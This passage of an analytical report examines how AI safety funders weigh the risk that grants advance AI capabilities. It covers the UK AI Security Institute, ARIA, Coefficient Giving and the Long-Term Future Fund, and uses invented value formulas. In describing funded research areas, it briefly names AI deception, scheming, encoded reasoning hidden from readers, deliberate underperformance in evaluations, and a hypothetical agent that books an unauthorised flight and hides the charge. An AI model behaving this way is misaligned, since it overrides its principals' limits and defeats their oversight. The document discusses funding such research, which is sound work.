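The Alignment Project relies on a broad scope rule. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project should help to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or help to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute lists questions by academic discipline and also accepts projects on questions outside the list. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the institute said it had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community underrates. If it is right, its grants should have a larger counterfactual effect on safety than grants in more popular areas.

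The *Learning Theory* part of the agenda covers training dynamics, inductive bias, scaling laws and singular learning theory. The institute justifies this work by arguing that developers control only a few settings in training and lack a theory to predict what kind of network will result. These settings include the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, and the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment. The institute hopes that a better theory would let developers forecast when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, or which schedule of learning rates would lead to harmful behaviour. Developers could then intervene "before harm is done and before money is spent".

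Many of the questions would interest a developer for commercial reasons. In the table below, the middle column follows the institute's reasoning, and the right-hand column is an inference from the questions.

| Question on the agenda | Possible safety use | Possible use to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Why do some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others? | Identifying settings that lead to harmful behaviour | Faster or cheaper training |
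| What affects the exponents in scaling laws? | Forecasting how systems will change with scale | Better performance from the same computing power |
| Which optimisers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour? | Training models that are less likely to deceive | More dependable products |
| Can complexity measures from singular learning theory predict changes in capability or honesty? | Early warning during training | Choosing which training runs to continue |

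The question about exponents may be the most valuable to developers. In the scaling formula given earlier, the term A/N^α is the part of the loss that falls as the model grows. To use invented values, reducing this term to a tenth requires a model about 2,150 times larger if α is 0.30 (10 to the power 1/0.30), but about 1,070 times larger if α is 0.33. Someone who learned how to raise α slightly could therefore halve the model size needed for a given improvement. The research might also show that nobody can change the exponent much, in which case it would help mainly with forecasting.

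Other questions are more closely related to safety. One is whether researchers can define a measurable sign that a reinforcement-learning system is concealing a goal of its own, and whether a simple scaling law can forecast when that sign will rise sharply. The UK AI Security Institute also asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during further training. Methods for answering these questions might have other uses, but the answers would be much less useful to someone who only wanted a more capable model.

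The institute comes nearest to an argument about differential benefit when it discusses training data. It observes that the field still mainly aims to reduce a model's loss as quickly as possible, and that developers don't understand precisely what each part of the data teaches. On that view, companies are neglecting knowledge that safety researchers need. This supports a high counterfactual value for s but doesn't establish a low value for c, because a company could use a better understanding of its data to reduce the loss faster. The learning-theory agenda contains no caution about such uses.

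The US and British terms could therefore lead to opposite decisions on the same proposal. A study of why certain batch sizes outperform others would fall outside the American programme if it tested no particular safety property. The same study would match a question on the British agenda almost word for word, and the applicants would mainly have to convince reviewers that the answer would help with alignment. They could make that case honestly and still produce results that helped developers more than alignment researchers.

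### First-round results and present status

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Most rejections therefore came at the short expression-of-interest stage, and the institute had told applicants that it would not give individual feedback to those it rejected. Outsiders cannot tell whether concern about capabilities played a part in any of the roughly 700 early rejections.

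When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said that new partners had raised the total funding available to £27 million, from about £15 million at the launch. *The Alignment Project*, the project's later home page, lists over £27 million as already awarded, to over 60 projects. If that figure is right, the average award was about £450,000. One of the three grants described in the announcement pays for work on a more predictable optimiser, including a test of whether a related change could speed up training, so a project could be funded even if it might help developers.

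The Alignment Project is closed to applications. The UK AI Security Institute had expected to reopen it in summer 2026, but now considers a similar programme unlikely this year and refers researchers to its other academic grants.

One of these schemes, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and offers up to £200,000 per project. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that would not happen without the money. The Alignment Project's criteria include no such written test of counterfactual effect. The test helps to ensure that the grant buys some additional safety, but if a project would not otherwise happen, the funder is also responsible for a larger share of any capabilities gain it gives developers. The test considers only whether the project itself would happen without the grant, and another team might reach the same findings by a different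 route.

### ARIA's conditions on the organisation

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) justified strict conditions in its June 2025 call for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme by citing the "potential externalities in case of insufficient risk management or security" (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). ARIA planned to give a single £18 million grant for this work. The programme originally aimed to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to make narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

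ARIA's assessment included the organisation itself. Successful applicants would need a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and a diverse board. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity and society. The technology included algorithms and code as well as finished models. Staff would work in an environment designed to prevent leaks of model weights (a trained network's parameters) and "concrete algorithmic ideas".

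For-profit companies could not receive the grant, and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. Both could set up an affiliated non-profit if it had its own board and legal structure. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of what an academic partnership might create.

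The application form allowed up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine organisational ones. Applicants had to explain how they would stop future profit incentives from compromising the mission, how they would choose and replace board members, and when they would publish an invention, patent it or keep it secret. They also had to propose ways to cooperate internationally without encouraging a race at the expense of safety. Reviewers scored organisational structure alongside technical ability, motivation and benefit to Britain. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders.

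ARIA seems to have treated governance itself as a research problem. In a notice on the government's Find a Tender service, it asked which mechanisms would keep an organisation's positive and negative externalities a major factor in its decisions. In its *Call for proposals* (2025), the administrative form for the £18 million grant, ARIA reserved the right to share applicants' general ideas about governance with their competitors to find the best structure.

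One of the technical questions also covered counterfactual safety benefit. Applicants had to choose measures of progress, record how existing tools performed on them, and predict their results over two years while allowing for general improvements in AI. This addresses Ren and colleagues' concern about safety scores that would have risen anyway. ARIA did not ask for a matching estimate of how much the project would advance capabilities. It even asked applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own work.

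Conditions of this kind can reduce c without any change to the research topic, because they make it less likely that an outside developer will get hold of the result. In the invented scaling-law example, where c was 0.15, a developer had a 50% chance of using a successful result. If secrecy cuts that to 5%, c falls to 0.015. But secrecy also keeps the result from other safety researchers, which might halve s from 1 to 0.5. The two policies then have these net values:

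V(published) = 1 − 0.15w

V(secret) = 0.5 − 0.015w

Secrecy is better only when w, the harm a reviewer attributes to capabilities gains, exceeds about 3.7. Below that, the reviewer should prefer publication. Secrecy would also suit a theory of learning less well than the work ARIA had in mind, because a secure organisation can use its own software, while a theory needs other researchers to check and extend it.

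The method is also expensive. A new institution with its own board and security team may make sense for an £18 million programme, but not for a £50,000 study of optimisers. A smaller funder could adopt part of the method, for example by agreeing with grantees in advance who will decide whether to publish a sensitive result. It would still have to trust those people to decide well under commercial pressure, which ARIA did not take for granted when it asked about lasting legal structures.

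ARIA offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but later cancelled this part of the programme. Its archive of calls, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the cancellation to "a strategic pivot". In a longer explanation, ARIA said that the pace of progress at the frontier had made it more useful to expand its mathematical tools than to invest in specialised AI systems. It did not suggest that the governance conditions had failed or deterred applicants, but because ARIA made no award, there is no evidence that they would have worked.

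ARIA changed the programme's applications work soon afterwards, and added that events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This also weakens the case for secrecy, because keeping one project's results secret prevents less harm if other organisations will soon release something comparable. Secrecy would still delay the use of those results for safety.

Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on open-source tools for proving that software is correct and on their use in cybersecurity. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects in this area and opened a further call in September. It now wants software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about possible attacks. NSF asked for something similar in 2023 but excluded defence against adversaries, which is now the main purpose of ARIA's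 programme.

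## How Coefficient Giving selects by research topic

Coefficient Giving's written rules for technical research apply at the choice of topic, earlier than ARIA's attempt to control who would get a project's results. The main example is the request for proposals (RFP) on technical AI safety (TAIS) that it opened in February 2025, while its name was still Open Philanthropy. A short main document covers the funder's motives and the application process. A much longer guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes the 21 research areas. Most areas have eligibility criteria, which a proposal must meet. Many also have example projects and nice-to-have criteria, which improve a proposal's chances.

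Open Philanthropy arranged the areas in five groups. It spread its stars (for favourites) and daggers (for a higher bar) unevenly among them.

| Group | Areas | With a star | With a dagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

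Most of the starred areas cover research that deliberately provokes bad behaviour, for example by planting a hidden flaw in a model and checking whether safety training removes it. Research on how networks learn falls mainly under "Theoretical study of inductive biases", one of the ten areas with neither mark.

The three topics marked with daggers, which staff were reluctant to fund, were more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to making superintelligence safe. Open Philanthropy considered the first two more appealing than tractable and thought the third had made no clear progress. It also doubted that its staff could tell useful proposals from misdirected ones in any of the three. It did not give the risk of advancing capabilities as a reason, even for new architectures, where a successful project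 could give developers a better design.

### From expression of interest to decision

A team that wanted to study when real networks depart from singular learning theory's predictions about stages in training would first have submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy expected to respond within two weeks, and it asked some applicants to revise and resubmit. If staff wanted to investigate further, they invited the team to send its research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget, preferably within six weeks.

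For a small grant, this information and a short video call would usually be enough. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their main concerns further. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and paid only after legal checks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. The deadline was 15 April 2025, but staff kept considering full proposals into August and September, applying a higher standard as time went on.

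The 300-word limit was a quarter of what the UK AI Security Institute allowed at the same stage, and it left applicants little room to discuss who else might use a result. Staff could later ask a team to connect its project to one of two scenarios. In one, AI agents with roughly human abilities accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the other, AI becomes so capable that present safety methods stop working. Open Philanthropy thought the second problem called for fundamental research towards a theory of how AI systems behave, and the singular learning theory team's best argument would be that its project is research of this kind.

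Applicants knew they might have to explain how their research would benefit safety, but no published step required them to explain how it might help AI developers. A reviewer could have raised this in the video call, but applicants who were worried about it had no rule to consult beforehand. Coefficient Giving also encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure, because the request for proposals was partly an experiment to measure demand.

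### The area on inductive biases

Applicants in this area could study why networks generalise so well, especially to data unlike their training data, and when they fail to. They could also study how likely scheming is to arise naturally and what would make it more or less likely. A third option was to investigate which internal structures networks tend to learn and how these develop during training.

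Open Philanthropy's staff thought experiments were usually better than theory for answering questions about current language models. But nobody can try every possible input to a model, and this problem will get worse as models become more capable. People may also have reason to distrust what an advanced AI tells them. In those cases, a theory might support predictions that experiments can't.

The suggested projects cover much of the research that this funder might worry about:

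- Investigate how real deep learning differs from the idealised learner in singular learning theory.
- Develop a theory of what networks learn easily in a simple setting, such as Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false values.
- Build toy models that learn a complex structure through a series of small steps.
- Compare the inductive biases of early training on text with those of later training on human feedback, when long-term goals may first appear.

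Open Philanthropy also wanted research to close two gaps between learning theory and practice. The theory's guarantees of generalisation are much weaker than what networks achieve, and it implies that networks must be exponentially larger than they need to be. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these questions "aren't directly related to risks from powerful AI", but hoped that the answers would better explain how networks learn and organise information.

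The project's benefit to safety and its possible help to developers are both indirect. Someone who understood why a network can be so much smaller than the theory requires might learn how to make it even smaller. An applicant could reasonably argue that the project is more likely to produce an explanation that nobody can use to improve anything, but the guide did not ask applicants to make that argument.

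Other areas also include work on training dynamics. Under "Toy models for interpretability", applicants could study how complicated internal circuits emerge from many small training steps. A starred area covers encoded reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning carries information that a human reader would miss. One suggested project is to track whether and when a reasoning model starts doing this during training.

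A team with a forecasting method like Howe's could therefore improve its chances by proposing to predict encoded reasoning, which fits a favourite area, instead of new abilities in general, which would have to fit an unmarked one. That project would probably be more useful for safety and less useful to a developer who wanted to choose the fastest training run. In such a case, a scope rule can improve differential safety benefit without anyone having to estimate it.

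### What real-world validity requires

The inductive-bias area has only one eligibility criterion, "real-world validity". To meet it, applicants must not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic conditions, and they must check that real networks do not commonly violate their theoretical claims. Their research must also be able to apply to powerful systems such as language models. Open Philanthropy preferred regular experiments, first on toy models and then on real language models as early as possible.

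The criterion excludes a theorem that holds only for a hypothetical learner. The singular learning theory team could meet it by training ordinary networks and recording whether they switch between solutions when the theory predicts they will. The funder has been interested in work on the kind of network developers use since at least 2021, when it requested alignment research on deep learning systems.

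A theory that describes real networks is more useful to safety researchers, but developers can use it too. Project A from the earlier example shows the effect. Suppose that A is a theory project, and that its safety gain of 2 and capabilities gain of 0.5 will materialise only if the theory holds for real networks. With V = s − w·c, its expected net value is

V = p(2 − 0.5w)

where p is the probability that the theory holds. Suppose that the criterion leads the team to redesign the project, raising p from 10% to 50%. If w is 3, the expected value rises from 0.05 to 0.25. If w is 5, it falls from −0.05 to −0.25. The ratio of safety to capabilities is 4 throughout. On these assumptions the criterion makes good projects better and harmful projects worse, and a reviewer needs some other way to tell them apart.

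In practice the criterion may help safety more than capabilities. A developer who gets an idea for a learning-rate schedule from a doubtful theory can try it on a cheap training run and keep it if the loss falls, even if the theory is wrong. A safety researcher who uses a theory to predict whether a future model will scheme may have no safe way to test the prediction, so the theory's assumptions matter much more. This argument is strongest for theories about scheming and weaker for research on why networks generalise, because developers may learn what to change from the experiments that validate a theory of generalisation.

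### Where a differential test enters

Some criteria elsewhere in the request partly serve as a differential test. The clearest example is the starred area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, where researchers look for inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. Eligible projects must concern what Open Philanthropy called competent violations, in which the model effectively pursues an undesirable goal. Hallucinations, misunderstandings and mistakes don't count, because staff expected them to become less common as developers made models more generally capable.

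For example, an AI agent might book a flight for the wrong day because it misread a message, which is a failure of competence. An agent that books an unauthorised flight and then hides the charge from its supervisor is breaking the rules competently. A more capable model will probably misread fewer messages, but it may also be better at hiding what it has done.

This criterion mainly concerns the counterfactual safety gain, s. Ren and colleagues similarly advised researchers to avoid safety problems that scale will solve. The criterion may also reduce c, since a project to stop ordinary mistakes would often make the whole model more useful. But Open Philanthropy gave only the safety gain as its reason. In the related areas on hidden flaws and on alternatives to adversarial training, it preferred competent violations but did not require them.

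Research on "externalizing reasoning" aims to train much smaller language models that reason poorly in a single pass through the network but well when they write out long chains of thought. This would let people read more of the reasoning. To be eligible, projects must go further in this direction than companies already have a commercial incentive to go, for example by starting from a model that already relies heavily on written reasoning.

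The effect of this test on c is uncertain. In the earlier invented scaling-law example, a developer had a 50% chance of using a successful result, and a quarter of the resulting gain was counterfactual, which gave c = 0.15. If companies would never have done the research themselves, all of the gain is counterfactual:

c = 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 0.6

This is four times the original figure. But if companies ignore the research because they would have little use for it, the 50% might fall to 5%, and c would be 0.06. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether companies neglect a line of research because it is useless to them or because it is too slow and risky to fund.

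Another criterion in the same area is that projects should widen the gap between a model's performance with and without written reasoning, which leaves room for capabilities research. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test with written reasoning and 40 without it. One team might change these scores to 60 and 15, and another to 85 and 40. Both widen the gap from 30 points to 45, but only the second team has built a more capable model. The requirement that the model be very weak in a single pass favours the first team, but no criterion counts the second team's higher score against it.

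The research area "Black-box LLM 'psychology'" covers the goals, values and habits that guide a model's decisions. Open Philanthropy said it did not plan to use this area to fund studies of how models learn new skills, understand language or interpret images. A proposal on learning mechanisms would not qualify here, but it might under inductive biases. The exclusion keeps the area focused on motives, and staff did not present it as a precaution against speeding up AI.

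### Where better performance counts in a project's favour

Open Philanthropy treated better performance as a possible benefit in several places. One starred area covers practical uses of white-box techniques, which use a model's internals. A suggested use is to bring out a model's full abilities during a safety evaluation, in case the model is deliberately performing badly. According to the guide, strong versions of these techniques could also be an understandable way to augment a trained model's capabilities, for example by finding parts of the weights that are only noise and removing them to improve performance.

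This directly improves capabilities in one of the funder's favourite areas. The guide doesn't warn applicants about it or ask them to confine the method to evaluations. A reviewer could still approve such a project, because an evaluation that underestimates a model's abilities is dangerous and the improvement from removing noise might be small. But the reviewer would need to compare s and c, which the criteria don't ask for.

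Efficiency also matters in two of the dagger areas. For moonshots that would substantially change how developers train AI, Open Philanthropy preferred approaches with some chance of needing about as much compute as current methods, though it would also consider approaches that needed more. For transparent architectures, it suggested designs that are easier to interpret and only slightly less capable than standard models. It also wanted researchers to analyse how much harder reaching frontier performance would be with the new design.

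These preferences have a good safety reason, because developers are unlikely to adopt a transparent architecture that costs ten times as much to run but might accept one that costs 20% more. The second design would make AI safer without making it more capable. However, the funder described only how far a design could fall behind and set no limit on improvement. A transparent architecture that was also twice as efficient would satisfy the preference, yet a reviewer with a high w might regard it as the worst possible outcome.

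In the comments on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety*, a February 2025 post of the guide on the Alignment Forum, one reader wanted more research on training methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge assess their answers. Another suspected that companies would adopt such methods anyway if they improved capabilities, and would otherwise ignore them because the case that they reduced risk would be too weak, so the funder's money would achieve little either way.

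The first reader replied that getting debate to work takes many awkward design decisions and expensive trials, so companies might not manage it quickly by themselves. The reader also argued that a method researchers had already refined would work better when companies first needed it. The sceptic later said the original objection was at least somewhat wrong. Both were arguing about how much the research would improve safety beyond what companies would achieve anyway. Neither proposed refusing the work because it might speed up AI development, though the sceptic's first possibility, that companies would use the methods for their own purposes, is a capabilities externality.

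### No general clause on capabilities

Neither the main request nor the guide contains a general clause on capabilities. Open Philanthropy didn't say in either document that it would refuse projects likely to accelerate AI development, and it didn't ask applicants to estimate how much their work would advance capabilities or to withhold sensitive results. The forms it sent to invited applicants could have included such questions, and staff could have rejected a proposal on these grounds without saying so publicly.

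The omission is unlikely to result from a general dislike of exclusion rules, because Coefficient Giving lists ineligible subjects in its separate request for work on AI governance. It excludes work that isn't likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks from AI, as well as proposals that fit another of its AI requests better. Neither exclusion concerns capabilities.

One possible explanation is that staff expected developers to make rapid progress whatever the funder did. Open Philanthropy began the 2025 request by predicting that steady progress, without any spectacular breakthrough, would produce the most capable AI system in history that year. If that progress doesn't depend on safety researchers, a modest theory grant could add very little to capabilities beyond what developers would achieve anyway. Staff may also have believed that their choice of topics had already excluded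 most dangerous proposals. Neither argument appears in the request, so both explanations are guesses.

### How staff choose

The request for proposals left much to reviewers' judgment. Jake Mendel, a member of the technical AI safety team, wrote in a hiring post, *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), that he could make decisions based on his "inside view", meaning his own assessment of the research. The team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to exceed $140 million in 2025. The 2024 figure is well above the $12 million that Transformer reported for technical alignment and oversight, perhaps because it used a narrower category.

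The team had only three grant investigators at the time, so each was responsible for more than $45 million a year on average. An investigator with that workload has little time to trace how a developer might use each result.

Individual expertise also affects which topics get funded. In a comment on the post, one of Mendel's colleagues said that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. Mendel had contributed to those parts of the request, could evaluate such proposals faster, and was more comfortable defending them to others. Whether a theory proposal gets funded, and whether anyone notices that it could also advance capabilities, may therefore depend heavily on one or two people. Having a specialist should make such risks easier to notice, since someone who understands a theory is more likely to see its other uses.

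Staff start shaping projects before a proposal arrives. Mendel said he spent most of his time trying to attract better proposals, by writing requests, suggesting topics to researchers and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. Jason Gross, for example, asked for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for a larger project on formally verifying software. They later founded a company, Theorem, and said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. An investigator with this much influence could also ask a team to drop an experiment that would mostly help developers. Mendel's post doesn't mention capabilities externalities, so it is unclear whether staff do this.

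The funder has since moved further towards finding its own projects. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff hiring post from May 2026, staff identify a gap in the field, recruit someone to fill it and help that person start quickly. They closed a request for proposals to free up time for this work. They also expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money in 2026, covering policy and other subjects as well as technical research. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of the field's funders, reports that Coefficient Giving now usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications.

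Coefficient Giving may issue requests for proposals again. Its technical team offers fellowships through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists writing part of a future request as a possible task. A fellow would review the literature and consult many outside experts, guided by a mentor on the team. Whoever drafts a section on learning theory could include a question about capabilities externalities, which would add a few lines to the form.

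When staff commission a project themselves, they still filter mainly by topic, but applicants and critics have no published criteria to examine. As with the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, the funder is also responsible for more of any capabilities gain, because the project would probably not have happened if the funder hadn't recruited its founder.

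## How fund managers decide at the Long-Term Future Fund

While Coefficient Giving moved towards finding its own projects, the Long-Term Future Fund mostly waited for people to apply, and a small group of managers voted on the applications. The fund closed in August 2026. EA Funds, the platform that ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each.

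The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to fund, such as AI safety research or policy, and only a minority of it on grants. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, described this approach in its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. A manager with that background is well placed to notice that a theory of learning has commercial uses, but has limited time to work out what they might be.

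### The path of an application

Some applications ended in a desk rejection, meaning that the fund turned them down without a full evaluation. Each of the others went to a lead evaluator, whom the fund called the principal investigator. This manager read the application closely and often interviewed the applicant, and might also look at earlier work, contact referees or consult outside experts. The evaluator then wrote a short assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. The scale and the threshold come from an August 2023 post for donors, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

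The managers used a different process for the fund's first grants of 2019, combining independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Asya Bergal, who later chaired the fund, recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that when she joined in June 2020 it had five managers and received about 50 applications in each of three yearly rounds. By early 2023 it was receiving about 90 a month (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In early 2025 the fund tried fixed rounds again, partly so that managers could recalibrate their thresholds.

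The chair and the director of EA Funds also reviewed the size of each grant. Managers often offered new grantees about 70% of what they thought the grantees could earn in industry. Many applicants could have worked for AI companies instead, and this fact later became part of the argument about capabilities.

### A threshold that moves with the money

The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold for funding an application depended on how much money it had. The fund worked out what budget it would need to apply each of its past thresholds, given the applications it had recently received.

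| Period | Average score needed | Six-month budget matching that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | $5 million |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million |

Suppose three managers each give a proposal on scaling laws a 4, while a fourth gives it −1 because they think it would help developers more than safety researchers. The average is 2.75, so the fund would have approved the proposal in June 2023 and rejected it in August, even though no manager had changed their mind about the risk.

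The managers promised never to fund a project they believed was net harmful in expectation, however much money they raised. This is the net rule from earlier, under which a funder refuses any project for which s − w·c is below zero. But the promise is about what "we" believe, and in the invented vote three of the four managers believe the project is good. The donor post doesn't give any single manager a veto.

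The scores also contain less information than their scale suggests. Managers mostly judged how likely an application was to reach the threshold rather than its cost-effectiveness, and they scored less carefully when an application was clearly above or below it. A low score could mean that the applicant seemed unsuited to the work, that the idea was weak, or that the manager feared what the research would make possible. Nobody could therefore calculate from the scores alone how often fear of advancing capabilities decided the result.

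### Acceptance rates and rough calculations

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those it didn't desk-reject, which implies that it desk-rejected about a quarter. Bergal and colleagues give a median response time of 29 days. The post for donors reports 263 grants from 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, or only 30%. The difference may come from applications that were still pending, but neither account explains it.

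By the end of this period, the fund often refused applications because it was short of money. The new threshold it adopted in late 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 the managers also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of applications above the threshold. A good project on training dynamics could therefore go unfunded even if no one had considered it dangerous.

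When a reader asked how often managers explicitly estimated a grant's value, one manager guessed that they did so for 5–20% of grants. Managers often received similar applications and saw little point in repeating the arithmetic. Another manager had estimated the value of whole classes of grant, such as grants to independent researchers, and then applied rough rules to individual cases.

In a separate reply, another grant evaluator said they more often compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one just worth making. If the breakeven grant costs $20,000 and a theorist asks for $60,000, the evaluator would ask whether funding the theorist was better than making three breakeven grants. This comparison accounts for cost, but the evaluator can include any capabilities externality only in their overall impression of the project, so a colleague who disagrees about the externality can't easily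 see how it was counted.

### A donor's objection and the managers' replies

In 2023 a potential donor wrote in a public comment thread that they would have given the fund $300,000 to $400,000 if they had not worried that AI safety was a front for funding AI capabilities, a theory they thought was at least partly true. They pointed out that several people connected with the fund had ties to organisations they considered dangerous, such as Anthropic. They did not expect to be persuaded, but suggested that other donors might want reassurance that giving was not actively harmful.

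Three fund managers replied, each giving a personal view. Linchuan Zhang said he could not show that a donation was definitely net positive because that would not be true, and that advancing capabilities more than safety was the most obvious way the fund could do harm. He thought the managers were "pretty conscious" of this risk but differed on how much weight to give it (w in the earlier formula) and on which projects carried it (c).

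Zhang guessed that the fund handled the problem better than most other funders with similar aims. He also thought that a donor with good judgment who cared above all about avoiding capabilities externalities, and who had good projects to choose from, could do better alone. He gave several reasons why readers of LessWrong, where many people are pessimistic about current alignment methods, might be worried:

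- The managers were on average more optimistic than those readers about prosaic alignment, meaning work on making systems built with current methods safe. Zhang expected such work to have larger capabilities externalities than other safety research.
- Some grantees went on to work at AI companies. He favoured safety jobs there, without much confidence, and was fairly strongly against other jobs.
- The fund had not tracked its harmful grants well, so he could not list its ten worst or estimate the damage, though it was working on this.

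The last admission matters most for judging the fund's screening, because without a list of grants that turned out badly, the managers could not check whether their scores had predicted the harm. Zhang evaluated few alignment grants because others were more technically qualified. He had raised concerns about all kinds of risky applications, but possibly never about advancing capabilities.

He also doubted that anyone working on the long-term future could be more than about 60–70% confident of doing more good than harm. He compared a grantmaker's decisions to many flips of a coin slightly biased towards good outcomes. With enough independent flips, the total is likely to be good. In an invented example, each of 100 grants has a 55% chance of doing one unit of good and a 45% chance of doing one unit of harm. The total is positive about 82% of the time if the grants are independent, but only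 roughly 60% of the time if the outcomes of any two grants have a correlation of 0.1.

Zhang thought that real grants were correlated, because they rest on shared assumptions, and that one very bad grant could outweigh many good ones. Both problems apply to research on how networks learn. If managers are wrong to think that a theory of training helps safety more than capabilities, they are probably wrong about every such grant, so dividing the money among 20 theorists gives little protection.

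Oliver Habryka, another manager, was also very worried and could offer no strong reassurance. He tried to counteract the problem in his own evaluations, but by then he was doing only a small minority of the fund's evaluations. He thought AI safety was unlikely to be a front for advancing capabilities. He found it more plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had captured the field and used it mainly to gain influence. He thought the money to be made from AI had distorted their views of the risks.

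### Whether the harm comes from research or from careers

The third manager, who worked at ARC Evals and made the tenfold guess discussed earlier, had recently done more of the fund's AI safety evaluations than anyone else. This manager argued that when people from the safety community had advanced capabilities, they had almost always done so on purpose, and gave GPT-3 as an example of an advance that was not a side effect of alignment research.

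Zhang's examples of past harm mostly fitted this account. He mentioned the founders of DeepMind, who started an AI company partly out of concern about safety, and the safety advocate who introduced them to their first investor. Neither example involved developers misusing a published safety paper.

The historical claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may appear. A company that launches a new model is easy to identify, but an engineer who borrows an idea from a paper on training dynamics may never mention it, so the visible cases will mostly be deliberate ones, whatever the true proportion. The argument also does little to answer the donor, who had complained about ties to AI companies. If people do more harm by founding or joining such companies than by publishing, a fund should consider what its applicants are likely to do next as well as what they propose to study.

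On that point the ARC Evals manager thought that refusing grants made things worse. Some researchers were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic simply because they wanted a secure job close to safety and could find little else. The manager strongly suspected that many of the good applicants the fund couldn't afford would be less likely to join such a company if they got a grant. One can write the grant's effect on capabilities as

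c = c_project − q·c_job

where c_project is the capabilities gain from the funded research, c_job is the gain the applicant would produce in a capabilities job, and q is the amount by which the grant lowers the probability of taking one. With invented values of 0.2 for the project, 1 for the job and 0.3 for q, c is −0.1, so the grant slows capabilities slightly. If q is 0.1, c is +0.1.

Zhang agreed that this was true while money was so scarce. If the fund could return to its lower threshold of early 2023, he would again want to support talented people who were still learning. He expected those grants to carry more capabilities risk than grants to people who had already turned down such jobs. A beginner no company would hire yet has a q near zero, and the training may later qualify them for a capabilities team.

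The formula also assumes that the company would leave the job empty or hire someone worse. The ARC Evals manager said in the same reply that there were so many capabilities researchers that people easily overestimate the effect of one or two. That makes a safety grant look less dangerous, but it also reduces c_job, and therefore the benefit of keeping someone out of a company.

Another participant listed ways that even successful safety research could backfire. Companies might respond to better safety methods by pushing capabilities further than they otherwise would, or the research might prevent a small accident that would have frightened governments into acting. This person still favoured funding promising alignment work because, without any, capabilities would almost certainly outpace alignment. That is a good argument for having a safety field, but a manager can't use it to decide whether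 a particular scaling-law project belongs in that field.

### Reasons given in the payout report

Bergal and colleagues explained about 15 of their grants at some length and described most of the others in one line. None of the longer explanations includes an estimate of how much a project might speed up AI development, but a few grants are relevant to the question.

Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager, evaluated a $167,480 grant to four researchers who wanted to detect dishonesty in advanced AI systems by examining their internal workings. He thought the method might reveal a dangerous model but would fail if developers trained the model to pass the test, so it could not fix the underlying problem. He supported the grant partly because it might slow capabilities growth, since even modest progress on detecting deception could help people argue for halting that growth in time. Strong references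 helped overcome his reservations about the applicants' short track record.

In two other cases, the concern is part of the grant's purpose. Nicholas Kees Dupuis received $120,000 to find ways of making language models useful for alignment research "without advancing capabilities". The managers didn't explain publicly how he would avoid advancing them, which is hard because a model that is better at alignment research may well be better at other research. Quinn Dougherty received $9,000 for a short workshop to criticise a new alignment research programme and evaluate how hazardous it was. The one-line description doesn't specify the hazard. Still, checking a programme this way before it grows costs little, and other funders could do the same for a theory of learning whose uses nobody can yet foresee.

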